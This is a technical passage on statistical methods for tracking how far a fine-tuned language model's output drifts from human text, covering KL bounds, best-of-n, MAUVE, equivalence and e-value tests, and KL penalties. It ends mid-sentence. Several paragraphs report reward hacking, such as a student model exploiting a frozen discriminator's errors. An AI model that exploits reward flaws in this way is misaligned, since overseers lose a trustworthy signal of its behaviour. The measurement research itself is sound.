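Averaging the log-odds over policy texts gives an estimate of KL with no built-in maximum. However, guaranteeing that the KL really is large requires assumptions about the distributions. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, studied methods that give a high-confidence lower bound on KL for any two distributions. They proved that such a method can rarely report more than log N nats, where N is the number of samples from the second distribution. For the KL from the policy to human text, N is the number of texts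 in the human corpus. The limit holds even if the tester knows the policy's probabilities exactly.

The proof uses a mixed source that produces human text, except that each text has a 1/N chance of coming from the policy. The mixed source gives every text at least 1/N of the probability that the policy gives it. The KL from the policy to the mixed source is therefore at most log N, so a valid method must nearly always return at most log N for the mixed source. But a sample of N texts from the mixed source has at least a one in four chance of containing no policy text, and it is then indistinguishable from a sample of human text. The method must therefore usually return at most log N for human text too.

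The limit is 6.9 nats with 1,000 human texts and 13.8 nats with a million. Certifying 50 nats would take about 5 × 10²¹ human texts. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for the more common case where the tester has only samples from both distributions.

Accuracy can certify only a smaller distance than the limit allows. If a classifier labels all 1,000 held-out texts correctly, we can be 95 percent confident that its true accuracy is at least 99.7 percent, which implies a KL divergence of at least 4.4 nats by the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality. A larger estimate from log-odds may be correct, but it relies on the classifier having learned the right probability ratios for texts that people almost never write.

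### Best-of-n sampling as an exact example

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, is a rare case where both the KL and the best possible accuracy have exact formulas. Here we compare against the base model instead of human text. Assume reward scores are continuous, so no two responses tie, and let u be a response's reward percentile among the base model's responses to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1.

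For the base model, u is uniform. The best of n responses falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. Since the base model's density is 1, nuⁿ⁻¹ is also the density ratio. It depends only on u and always rises with u, so the best classifier simply labels a response "best-of-n" if its reward percentile is high enough. The average logarithm of the ratio gives the KL from best-of-n to the base model:

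$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The best cutoff is the percentile u* at which the ratio equals 1, and the two probabilities of falling below it give the TV:

$$u^*=n^{-1/(n-1)},\qquad \mathrm{TV}=u^*-(u^*)^n$$

For n = 2 the cutoff is 1/2. A base response falls below it half the time and a best-of-two response a quarter of the time, so TV is 0.25 and the best accuracy is 62.5 percent. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives formulas for these and several other divergences, including the KL in the opposite direction, n − 1 − log n. The fourth column of the table uses whichever of the two inequalities gives the higher minimum.

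| n | KL, best-of-n to base | Best accuracy | KL implied by that accuracy | KL, base to best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 62.5% | at least 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 89% | at least 1.21 | 12.2 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 96% | at least 1.89 | 58.8 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.6% | at least 4.17 | 1,016 |

Between n = 64 and n = 1,024, the KL from best-of-n to the base model nearly doubles, but the best classifier's accuracy rises by less than four percentage points. The KL in the opposite direction grows from 59 to over 1,000 nats, because the base model often writes low-scoring responses that best-of-1,024 almost never selects. At n = 60,000, the largest value in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the best classifier's accuracy is 99.99 percent. On 1,000 held-out texts, it would make about four errors at n = 1,024 and usually none at n = 60,000.

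AUROC saturates too. When the classifier's score is the reward percentile, AUROC is n/(n + 1), which is 0.94 for n = 16 and 0.999 for n = 1,024. This is also the probability that a best-of-n response beats a fresh base response on reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this win rate is at most n/(n + 1).

Beirami and colleagues also showed that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. If a model gives one of two equally likely answers and the reward prefers one of them, the KL can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with n. No classifier can exceed 75 percent accuracy in this example. For long responses, the formula is nearly exact if ties in reward are negligible. Beirami and colleagues bound the error by 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability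 of the most likely response. With δ at one in a million and n = 64, the error is below 0.01 nats.

A classifier that sees only the text will usually do worse than one that uses the reward score, because it has to learn which texts the reward model scores highly. To check a measurement pipeline, the tester can therefore draw best-of-16 samples from the base model and train the usual classifier to separate them from ordinary samples. If its accuracy is 60 percent when 89 percent is possible, it is missing most of the change that optimizing this reward produces.

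### Ways around saturation

Log-odds become unreliable just when accuracy stops being informative. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that classifiers typically estimate density ratios well when the KL is below about 20 nats, but often very badly when it is much larger, which they call the *density-chasm problem*. Raising a policy text's log-odds from 10 to 20 lowers the loss on that text by less than 0.00005, so training does very little to make the value accurate. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) describes the same effect as a loss that becomes flatter around its optimum as the distributions move apart. Adding data is an inefficient remedy, since in Rhodes and colleagues' toy example the sample size had to grow exponentially for the error to fall linearly.

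The simplest alternative is to classify shorter excerpts. Suppose, as in the earlier example with sentences, that each token adds independent, normally distributed evidence. Two checkpoints with accuracies of 99.9 and 99.99 percent on 400-token texts would then have accuracies of about 78 and 82 percent on 25-token excerpts, a difference that is much easier to detect with a test set of ordinary size. The excerpt length must be the same for every checkpoint. The result describes only drift visible within 25 tokens, so it might miss a policy that has started to repeat itself after 300 words.

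Another option is to give the classifier only some features of each text. Doing so can never increase TV, and it may bring a saturated comparison back into a useful range. Damani and colleagues did something similar without a classifier. They had GPT-5.5 label 200 stories on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing, each with three to ten possible values. They calculated the TV between the model's and people's distributions for each feature and averaged the results. This average can't be too low because of a poorly trained classifier, but it is biased upward in small samples. With 200 stories from each of two identical sources, a feature with ten equally common values would show a TV of about 0.12 by chance. The average also ignores combinations of features, so a model could match people on tone and on genre even if all its horror stories were cheerful.

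Rhodes and colleagues' own solution, *telescoping density-ratio estimation*, divides one easy classification problem into several harder ones. It creates intermediate distributions, called waymarks, between the two original ones and trains a classifier on each neighboring pair. The ratios multiply, so the log ratios add:

$$\log\frac{p_0(x)}{p_m(x)}=\log\frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}+\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}+\dots+\log\frac{p_{m-1}(x)}{p_m(x)}$$

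If the log ratio for a text is 40, eight classifiers might each have to estimate about 5, a range where classifiers work well. Rhodes and colleagues used this method to accurately estimate mutual information, a special case of KL, at more than 30 nats. This is consistent with the log N limit, which concerns guarantees that hold for every pair of distributions.

Good waymarks are hard to make for text. For discrete data, Rhodes and colleagues take some parts of each example from one distribution and the rest from the other. With prose, this could mean joining the first half of a human answer to the second half of a policy's answer. A classifier could then recognize the waymark by the abrupt join, so neighboring distributions would be as easy to separate as the original two.

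For a fine-tuned model, the base model is a more natural waymark. The log ratio between the current policy and the base model can be computed directly from their probabilities, so only the ratio between the base model and human text needs a classifier. However, that classifier would have to score the current policy's texts after being trained on the base model's. A similar mismatch between training and use caused no trouble in Rhodes and colleagues' experiments, but they advised further study.

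Later work has tried other ways to estimate the ratio when the distributions are far apart. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) uses multinomial logistic regression, which trains one classifier on several distributions at once. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) addresses distributions that barely overlap, where the ratio is ill-defined. If a policy writes things people never write, it has this problem, and no estimator can give a meaningful finite KL from the policy to people.

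### MAUVE

Classifier accuracy is one of many measures of the distance between two samples. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) compares 118 of them. A common choice for generated text is MAUVE (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), which was designed to compare a model's text with human text and involves no training on the labels.

The software converts each text into an embedding with a pretrained language model, originally GPT-2 Large. It pools the embeddings from both sources, groups them into k clusters, and counts how many texts from each source fall into each cluster. This turns the human and model samples into two histograms, P and Q. The KL between the histograms can be infinite if one source has no texts in some cluster, so MAUVE compares each of them with a mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. Every value of λ between 0 and 1 gives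 a point

$$\big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R)},\ e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R)}\big)$$

The first coordinate is low when the model writes text that people rarely write, and the second is low when the model fails to write text that people do write. MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points. It is 1 when the histograms are identical and approaches 0 as they overlap less.

The constant c only rescales the result, but its effect is large. If the three kinds of response in the earlier example were the clusters, the point for λ = 1/2 would be (0.91, 0.89) with c = 1 and (0.61, 0.54) with c = 5. A MAUVE score of 0.6 therefore can't be interpreted without the settings, whereas an accuracy of 80 percent always implies a TV of at least 0.6. The two approaches estimate related quantities, since the two KL values at λ = 1/2 average to the Jensen-Shannon divergence. But the classifier learns which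 differences help tell the texts apart, while MAUVE can detect only differences that change which cluster a text falls in.

Studies disagree about how sample size affects MAUVE. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), every generator scored higher with 128 samples than with 1,024, and the gap between the best and worst on one dataset shrank from 0.62 to 0.36. *GEMCo* (2026), a study of synthetic counselling conversations, reports that MAUVE rises with sample size. The number of clusters may explain the disagreement. With many clusters and few texts, chance makes even identical sources look different, so adding texts raises the score. But if the number of clusters grows with the sample, the finer grouping also reveals more real differences, which lowers the score. *SOL* (2026) confirms that the score for one model on one dataset depends on both numbers. The theory in *MAUVE Scores for Generative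 Models* (2022) suggests increasing the number of clusters with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as many texts would need twice as many clusters.

The embedding can also hide drift. *SOL* replaced tokens at the beginning of texts with random ones, and MAUVE did not detect the change when it used the model's last hidden state as the embedding. Averaging the states over the whole text made the change detectable, but the score then saturated after a little corruption. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) found that several popular embedding models use only the first 75 to 256 tokens of a text by default, and that weaker embedding models can inflate the score.

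Text length confounds MAUVE as much as it confounds a classifier. *GEMCo* divided real counselling messages from the same source into a short half and a long half, and MAUVE between the halves was only 0.060. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026), one GPT-2 model's MAUVE score varied between 0.58 and 0.83 depending on where the texts were cut. At all five lengths tested, MAUVE failed to rank human text first, ordinary language models second and diffusion models last.

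MAUVE can still be useful for comparing checkpoints if the embedding model, number of clusters, sample size and text length are fixed. It takes little compute, and its two coordinates show whether the policy is adding unusual text or losing variety, which a single accuracy figure does not. A tester can see how much of a low score comes from noise by computing MAUVE between two halves of the human corpus, each the same size as the samples in the main comparison.

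## Tracking drift over a training run

Testing whether each checkpoint's output has the same distribution as the human corpus can't show a developer whether the policy is moving away from human text during training. The two distributions already differed before fine-tuning, so with enough texts the test would reject equality at step 0 and at every later checkpoint, whether drift was growing or shrinking.

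A useful null hypothesis is that the policy is no further from human text than it was at step 0, or that its drift is within a tolerance the tester set beforehand. The null that the policy is unchanged since step 0 is less useful, because a sensitive test can reject it after very little training. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) detected a single step of fine-tuning by comparing the average log probabilities that a model gave to one output token.

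### Comparing two distances

Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015), in *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models*, developed a test for the first of these nulls. It assumes that neither of two models matches the real data and tests which one is closer, using MMD as the distance. Write H for the human texts, and Q₀ and Qₜ for policy samples from step 0 and step t. The statistic is

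$$z=\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2(H,Q_t)-\mathrm{MMD}^2(H,Q_0)}{\sqrt{V_t+V_0-2C}}$$

where Vₜ and V₀ are the variances of the two estimates and C is their covariance. A large positive z is evidence that the policy has moved away from human text.

The two distance estimates covary because they use the same human texts. An unusual batch of human texts tends to push both estimates in the same direction, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the error. When Bounliphone and colleagues split the human sample in two to make the estimates independent, the test lost power. A tester should therefore compare every checkpoint with the same human texts.

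The same reasoning applies to classifier accuracy. If the policy answers the same prompts at both checkpoints, some of the variation between prompts also cancels. The simplest way to account for all this is a bootstrap that repeatedly resamples the prompts with all their texts and recalculates the change in accuracy each time.

Keeping the human texts fixed also prevents changes in human writing from looking like drift. In *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), a detector estimated that AI had generated 2.3 percent of the sentences in abstracts from 2010 and 15.1 percent in abstracts from 2020, although people had written all of them.

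### Showing that drift is small

If a relative test finds no increase, the policy may not have drifted further, or the test may have had too few texts to detect the drift. Liu and Gandy (2026) give this ambiguity as the reason for *equivalence tests* in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*. The null hypothesis in these tests is that the distance is at least θ, a margin chosen in advance, so rejecting it is evidence that the distance is smaller than θ.

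Suppose the tester will accept a rise in classifier accuracy of less than 5 percentage points. The test rejects the null hypothesis that the rise is 5 points or more if the measured change plus 1.645 standard errors is below 5. A measured rise of 1 point with a standard error of 1.4 passes, since the upper limit is 3.3. With a standard error of 3, the limit is 5.9 and the result is inconclusive. The classic procedure, TOST (two one-sided tests), also rules out a large fall, but a tester worried only about drift away from human text can skip that second test.

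Liu and Gandy's own tests use kernel distances such as MMD. They found that a normal approximation can produce too many false claims of equivalence when the margin is small. A bootstrap version controlled the error rate but had less power. They also suggest choosing the margin from the data, as the smallest one that gives the test a certain power. This is convenient, but a margin set by the test's power may allow more drift than the developer should accept.

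A policy can also pass an equivalence test because the classifier used to measure distance is poor. Such a classifier has an accuracy near 50 percent at every checkpoint, so the measured change is small even if the policy has drifted. Passing is therefore weak evidence unless the same classifier has already detected a known change, such as best-of-16 sampling.

The null hypothesis of a drift alarm can also include a tolerance. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) tests the null hypothesis that the distance between an original model and its current version is at most ε. With too little data, this test raises no alarm, whereas an equivalence test fails to show that the drift is small. The alarm is therefore suited to routine monitoring, and the equivalence test to supporting a claim that a finished model has barely drifted.

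Richter and colleagues chose the tolerance ε by measuring changes they considered harmless. Changing the sampling settings of Llama3-8B-Instruct shifted the toxicity scores of its responses by a distance of 0.0038. With ε set to that value, the test flagged all five versions they had fine-tuned on ordinary instruction tasks. It did not consistently flag any of the five when ε was 0.076, the model's distance from a version trained to refuse less. Because the conclusion depended so heavily on ε, the tester has to justify the choice before seeing the results.

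### Frozen and retrained classifiers

A tester can train one classifier on step-0 samples and use it for every checkpoint, or train a new one for each checkpoint. Results from the frozen classifier are comparable across checkpoints because its accuracy on the held-out human texts never changes, so any change in overall accuracy comes from the policy's texts. However, it can detect only the kinds of difference that existed at step 0.

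Suppose again that people write bulleted lists in 10 percent of their answers and the step-0 policy does so in 50 percent, with no other difference. A classifier that labels lists "policy" is then right 70 percent of the time. By step 1,000, the policy writes lists as rarely as people do, but it opens 60 percent of its answers by praising the question, which people do in 2 percent of theirs. The frozen classifier's accuracy falls to 50 percent, even though the policy still differs from people. A retrained classifier would reach (0.60 + 0.98)/2, or 79 percent.

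A detector trained on one model version and then frozen can miss nearly all text from later versions. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, and set each detector to flag 1 percent of human abstracts. Detectors trained on the version they were judging caught a median of 99.9 percent of its rewrites, but one frozen at GPT-4 caught at most 0.6 percent of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward. Another, frozen at Qwen2.5, still caught 86 percent of the rewrites by Qwen3.8. Checkpoints from one training run usually resemble each other more than separate model releases do, so a frozen classifier may stay accurate for longer when tracking a run. Still, a fall in its score is weak evidence that the policy's text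 has become more like human text.

Retraining the classifier finds the new differences but changes how it scores the same text. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that a discriminator's score for a response depends on which version of the policy supplied its training examples. In the example above, the step-0 classifier treats a list as strong evidence that the policy wrote the text, while the step-1,000 classifier treats it as no evidence. Scores for individual texts therefore can't be compared between the two classifiers, but their accuracies can if both learned equally well. The tester should keep the architecture, training-set size and tuning procedure the same, and should train several classifiers per checkpoint with different random seeds to see how much accuracy varies by chance.

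It also helps to run each retrained classifier on saved texts from step 0. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used a similar method to monitor products whose outputs a language model grades. The grader regularly rescored a fixed set of human-labeled examples, so any shift in their scores had to come from the grader. In 60 of 60 runs, the method correctly attributed a change of grader version to the grader. Shifts in a drift classifier's scores are harder to interpret, because a retrained classifier changes partly in response to the policy. But if the step-1,000 classifier can no longer distinguish step-0 texts from human ones, the policy has probably lost its original differences from human text and developed new ones.

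| Frozen classifier | Retrained classifier | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The policy does more of what already set it apart |
| Flat | Rises | The policy has developed new differences |
| Falls | Flat or rises | New differences have replaced old ones |
| Falls | Falls | The policy has moved closer to human text |

The retrained classifier could have learned the same cues as the frozen one, so if it is clearly less accurate, it probably had too little training data.

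The frozen classifier takes little enough compute to run at every checkpoint for routine monitoring. The tester should also run a retrained classifier at a few planned checkpoints and at the end of training. The tester needs both results before publishing a trend or claiming that drift has stopped or reversed.

Neither kind is a reliable measure if the policy trains against it. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a student model for responses that a discriminator could not tell from those of its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. When the discriminator was frozen, the student was exploiting its errors after about 300 steps and writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's. Training the discriminator alongside the student prevented this for thousands of steps. Damani and colleagues also train their discriminator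 alongside the policy. Whether the discriminator is frozen or trained with the policy, measuring drift requires a separate classifier that isn't used in the reward.

### Repeated looks

Each additional test is another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level and no real change, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

Tests on successive checkpoints usually share human texts, so they are not independent, and the chance of at least one false alarm is often lower than it would be for independent tests. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors side by side, each with a 1 percent false alarm rate. Independent detectors would together have flagged 21 percent of human abstracts, but these flagged 11.9 percent because their false alarms often fell on the same abstracts. That is still about twelve times the rate for a single detector.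 Testing after every new observation can produce far more false alarms. Li found that the common practice of repeating a z-test on a rolling window raised a false alarm in 75 percent of data streams in which nothing had changed.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 planned checkpoints and an overall level of 5 percent, each test uses a level of 0.25 percent. Detecting a given change with 80 percent power then takes a little over twice as many texts as a single test at 5 percent. The correction works even if the tests are dependent, but the tester has to fix the number of tests in advance, and training runs often go on longer than planned.

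### Tests that stay valid at every look

*Anytime-valid* tests let the tester check the results as often as they like and stop whenever they choose. They rely on *e-values*, non-negative numbers whose average is at most 1 if the null is true. The tester multiplies the e-values from successive batches and uses the running product to measure the evidence against the null. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this product ever reaches 20 under the null is at most 1/20, so a tester who rejects the null at 20 has a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent over the whole run.

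Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, describe the total as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 and, before learning who wrote each text, stakes a fraction λ of it on the classifier's guess. If p̂ is the classifier's probability that the text came from the policy, the wealth changes by

$$K_{\text{new}}=K_{\text{old}}\,\big(1+\lambda\,w\,(2\hat p-1)\big)$$

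where w is 1 for a policy text and −1 for a human one. Suppose the wealth is 1, λ is 0.5 and p̂ is 0.8. If the policy wrote the text, the wealth rises to 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3. If a person did, it falls to 0.7. When the two distributions are equal and each source is equally likely, the average is 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. If the classifier always gave its guess a probability of 0.8 and was right 80 percent of the time, the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 22 texts.

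After each bet, the text joins the training data and the classifier can update. Because each text is used for testing before training, the method needs no permanent held-out set.

*E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that works on batches. For each text, it divides the classifier's probability for the correct label by that label's share of the batch, and then multiplies the results. In a balanced batch, the text above would contribute 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 if the policy wrote it and 0.4 if a person did, the same as staking everything. One confident mistake can then erase most of the accumulated evidence. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.99 that the policy wrote a text that a person wrote, the factor is 0.02, a 98 percent reduction. Pandeva and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the classifier's probability with the label's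 share of the batch, while Podkopaev and Ramdas adjust the stake to how well earlier bets did. On image data, Pandeva and colleagues' test reached full power with fewer samples than standard classifier tests, although on photographs of faces it had less power at the smallest sample sizes.

Both methods test for equality, which is the wrong null hypothesis for tracking drift. Richter and colleagues' test allows a tolerance ε by dividing each factor by e^ε. If the distance is at most ε, each factor averages at most 1 + ε before the division. Since 1 + ε is never more than e^ε, the result is still an e-value. In their experiments, a few hundred prompts were often enough to detect a changed model. They warn that the test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

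A similar bet can use a frozen classifier to test whether the policy has moved away from human text. For each new prompt, the tester draws one response from the current policy and one from the saved step-0 policy. The score d is 1 if the classifier labels only the current response "policy", −1 if it labels only the step-0 response that way, and 0 otherwise. To test whether the share of responses labeled "policy" has risen by more than 2 percentage points, the tester multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(d − 0.02) after each prompt. With λ = 0.3, the factors are 1.294 for d = 1, 0.694 for d = −1 and 0.994 for d = 0. If the share had risen from 65 to 80 percent, the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 140 prompts. This test needs no more human texts once the classifier is trained, but it misses new differences because the classifier is frozen.

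A long stretch without drift can make these tests slower to detect a later change, because losing bets reduce the wealth. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats monitoring as change-point detection, where the data follow one distribution up to an unknown time and another afterwards. Such methods can also miss real changes. In Li's experiments, a classical change detector controlled false alarms but detected one real change only 8 percent of the time.

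### A worked training run

In this invented example, a tester retrains the classifier at each checkpoint and tests it on 2,000 held-out texts, half from each source. The control compares two human corpora. The standard error of an accuracy a on n independent texts is √(a(1 − a)/n).

| Comparison | Accuracy | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human against human | 51% | 1.1 | 48.8–53.2% |
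| Step 0 | 71% | 1.0 | 69.0–73.0% |
| Step 500 | 74% | 1.0 | 72.1–75.9% |
| Step 1,000 | 83% | 0.8 | 81.4–84.6% |

The control is less than one standard error above chance, so these two human corpora are hard to tell apart. Step 0 is about 19 standard errors above chance, so the policy's output clearly differed from human text before this training began.

The rise of 3 points by step 500 is less certain. If the two tests are independent, the standard error of the change is √(1.01² + 0.98²), or 1.4 points. That gives a z of 2.1 and a one-sided p-value of 0.017. Using the same human texts in both tests would reduce the standard error, to 1.2 points if the classifiers' errors on those texts had a correlation of 0.5.

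But this calculation leaves out random variation in training. Suppose retraining with another random seed typically changes accuracy by 1 point. The standard error of the change is then about 1.9 points, even with shared human texts, and the p-value is about 0.05. With two planned comparisons against step 0, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.025, so the rise by step 500 is not statistically significant.

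The tester also hasn't shown that drift stayed small. Even ignoring training noise, the upper limit for an equivalence test is 3 + 1.645 × 1.4, or 5.3 points, so the test fails with a margin of 5 points. A clear answer would require more texts and more seeds. If averaging over seeds removed most of the training noise, about 3,500 held-out texts per checkpoint would be enough to detect a 3-point rise with 80 percent power at the 2.5 percent level.

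The later changes are much clearer. Accuracy rose by 9 points between steps 500 and 1,000 and by 12 points over the whole run. These increases are 4.7 and 6.2 standard errors, if the errors include training noise and are not reduced for shared texts. Both would remain significant after a correction for testing 20 checkpoints.

The model's text became easier for classifiers to distinguish from human text, but the run doesn't show that TV rose by 0.24. The minimum TV implied by the accuracies went from 0.42 to 0.66, and the true TV at step 0 could have been well above 0.42. If the frozen step-0 classifier still scored 71 percent at step 1,000, most of the increase in accuracy would come from differences it had never learned.

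### What a report must state

Someone reading a drift measurement can't judge it without the following:

- The source, date and size of the human corpus, who wrote it, and whether it stayed the same throughout the run.
- The checkpoints, prompts, decoding settings and number of samples per prompt.
- What the tester did about topic, length and formatting, with results before and after controlling for length, and the human-against-human result.
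- The classifier, its input and its training-set size, whether it was frozen or retrained, and how much its accuracy varied between seeds.
- The numbers of held-out human and policy texts, and how the tester kept prompts and authors from appearing in both training and test sets.
- Accuracy on human texts and on policy texts separately, the AUROC, and a confidence interval for each change as well as for each score.
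- The exact null hypothesis, any tolerance, the reason for choosing it, and whether the tester chose it before seeing the results.
- The number of checkpoints tested, including any left out of the report, and the correction for repeated looks.
- The result of comparing two independent samples from the same checkpoint. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this check to find out how much apparent drift is noise.
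- Separate results for each type of prompt. Li found that drift confined to one topic could go undetected when the monitor pooled all topics.
- Examples of the texts that the classifier identified most confidently, so that readers can see what changed.

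## Reading discriminability next to the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning software usually already logs the KL divergence from the current policy to the reference policy, which is one measure of drift. It requires no classifier, and it has no maximum, so it doesn't saturate. But it measures distance from the model's starting point, while discriminability against a human corpus measures distance from human text, so a policy can move a long way by one measure and hardly at all by the other.

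### What a KL penalty produces

For a prompt x, the penalized objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The policy that maximizes it is, as before, the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. To see why this is the maximum, solve the formula for the reward and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

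$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as evidence.

Taking logarithms of the optimum gives the density ratio between the trained policy and the reference:

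$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

For a given prompt, the log density ratio between the optimal policy and the reference is the reward divided by β, plus a constant. The best classifier therefore labels a response "policy" when its reward is high enough, so successful optimization is detectable by construction. Suppose the reference solves a problem 20 percent of the time, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy then solves it 65 percent of the time, and a classifier that only checks whether the answer is correct identifies the source 72 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, the policy almost always succeeds and the classifier's accuracy reaches 90 percent. The reward in this example has no flaws, so being able to distinguish a policy from its reference is not evidence of overoptimization.

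Testers can use the reference policy, as well as best-of-16 samples, to check a trained classifier. Developers have both models' probabilities, so they can estimate the total variation distance between policy and reference by averaging max(0, 1 − π_ref/π) over policy responses. If the estimate is 0.45, the best possible accuracy at telling the two models' responses apart is about 72 percent, and the tester can compare the text classifier's accuracy with that limit.

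### Estimating KL from log probabilities

The software estimates the KL from the two models' log probabilities on sampled responses. In RLHF, it usually does this token by token, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Each token gets its own share of the penalty, while the reward model's score comes at the end of the response.

The per-token estimate has several versions. Let ρ be the reference policy's probability for the sampled token divided by the current policy's. Suppose only two tokens are possible, the current policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reference gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The true KL is then 0.144 nats.

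| Estimator | Formula | If the first token comes up | If the second comes up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −log ρ | 0.69 | −0.41 | 0.144 |
| K2 | ½(log ρ)² | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.161 |
| K3 | ρ − 1 − log ρ | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.144 |

K1 and K3 are both right on average, but K1 varies more and can be negative for a single token. K2 is slightly off.

An unbiased estimate can still produce a faulty penalty. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared K1 and K3 when subtracted from the reward and when added to the training loss. K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise but no penalty, and several runs that used it became unstable. K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β they tried. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, popularized K3 in the loss. This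 version trained stably, although its gradient resembles that of a KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy. Only K1 in the reward had the correct gradient, and it gave the best models. With Qwen2.5-7B and β at 0.05, it beat K3 in the loss by a relative 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on science questions outside the training domain. Two runs with the same β may therefore have had quite different penalties, so any comparison of their drift should note the estimator and its position.

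### Current practice

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value of β in RLVR and uses β = 1 as a stress test. Many recipes use no penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this to the two 2025 papers that introduced the recipes Dr. GRPO and DAPO, which treat the penalty as too conservative for long reasoning. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also sets β to 0, on the grounds that the penalty can do harm when the reward is exact.

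In a small experiment reported in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) taught an 85-million-parameter model to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight. Success depended on a few critical tokens where the model had to depart from its earlier habits, and the standard KL penalty discouraged these departures. Weakening the penalty wherever the original model was unsure made learning much faster. Shah and colleagues likewise found that performance fell as β, the weight on the penalty, rose. But when they trained on responses from older copies of the policy, as large runs often do to save time, a penalty stabilized some runs that were otherwise unstable.

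Dropping the penalty also has a drawback. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points to growing evidence that RLVR reduces the variety of a model's answers, so that the base model sometimes solves more problems than the trained model when both get many attempts. Without a penalty, all policies that always succeed score equally on the objective, however strangely they write. Developers can still log the KL, but nothing in the objective limits it.

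Keeping the KL penalty does not always prevent reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on a weaker judge's scores and evaluated it with a stronger judge. Reward hacking was similar at penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

Some developers replace the reference policy during training with a recent copy of the policy being trained. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that these resets worked better in RLHF than a fixed β or one that shrank on a schedule. Resets also make the logged KL misleading, because it is measured from the latest reference instead of the original model. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the policy after five rounds is the same as if β had been a fifth as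 large from the start. In the example with the 20 percent success rate and β at 0.5, the fifth policy is 1.6 nats from the original model but less than 0.001 nats from its latest reference. A developer who resets the reference should keep the original model and measure the KL to it as well.

### The part of the distance that the penalty leaves out

The KL from the policy to human text splits into two terms:

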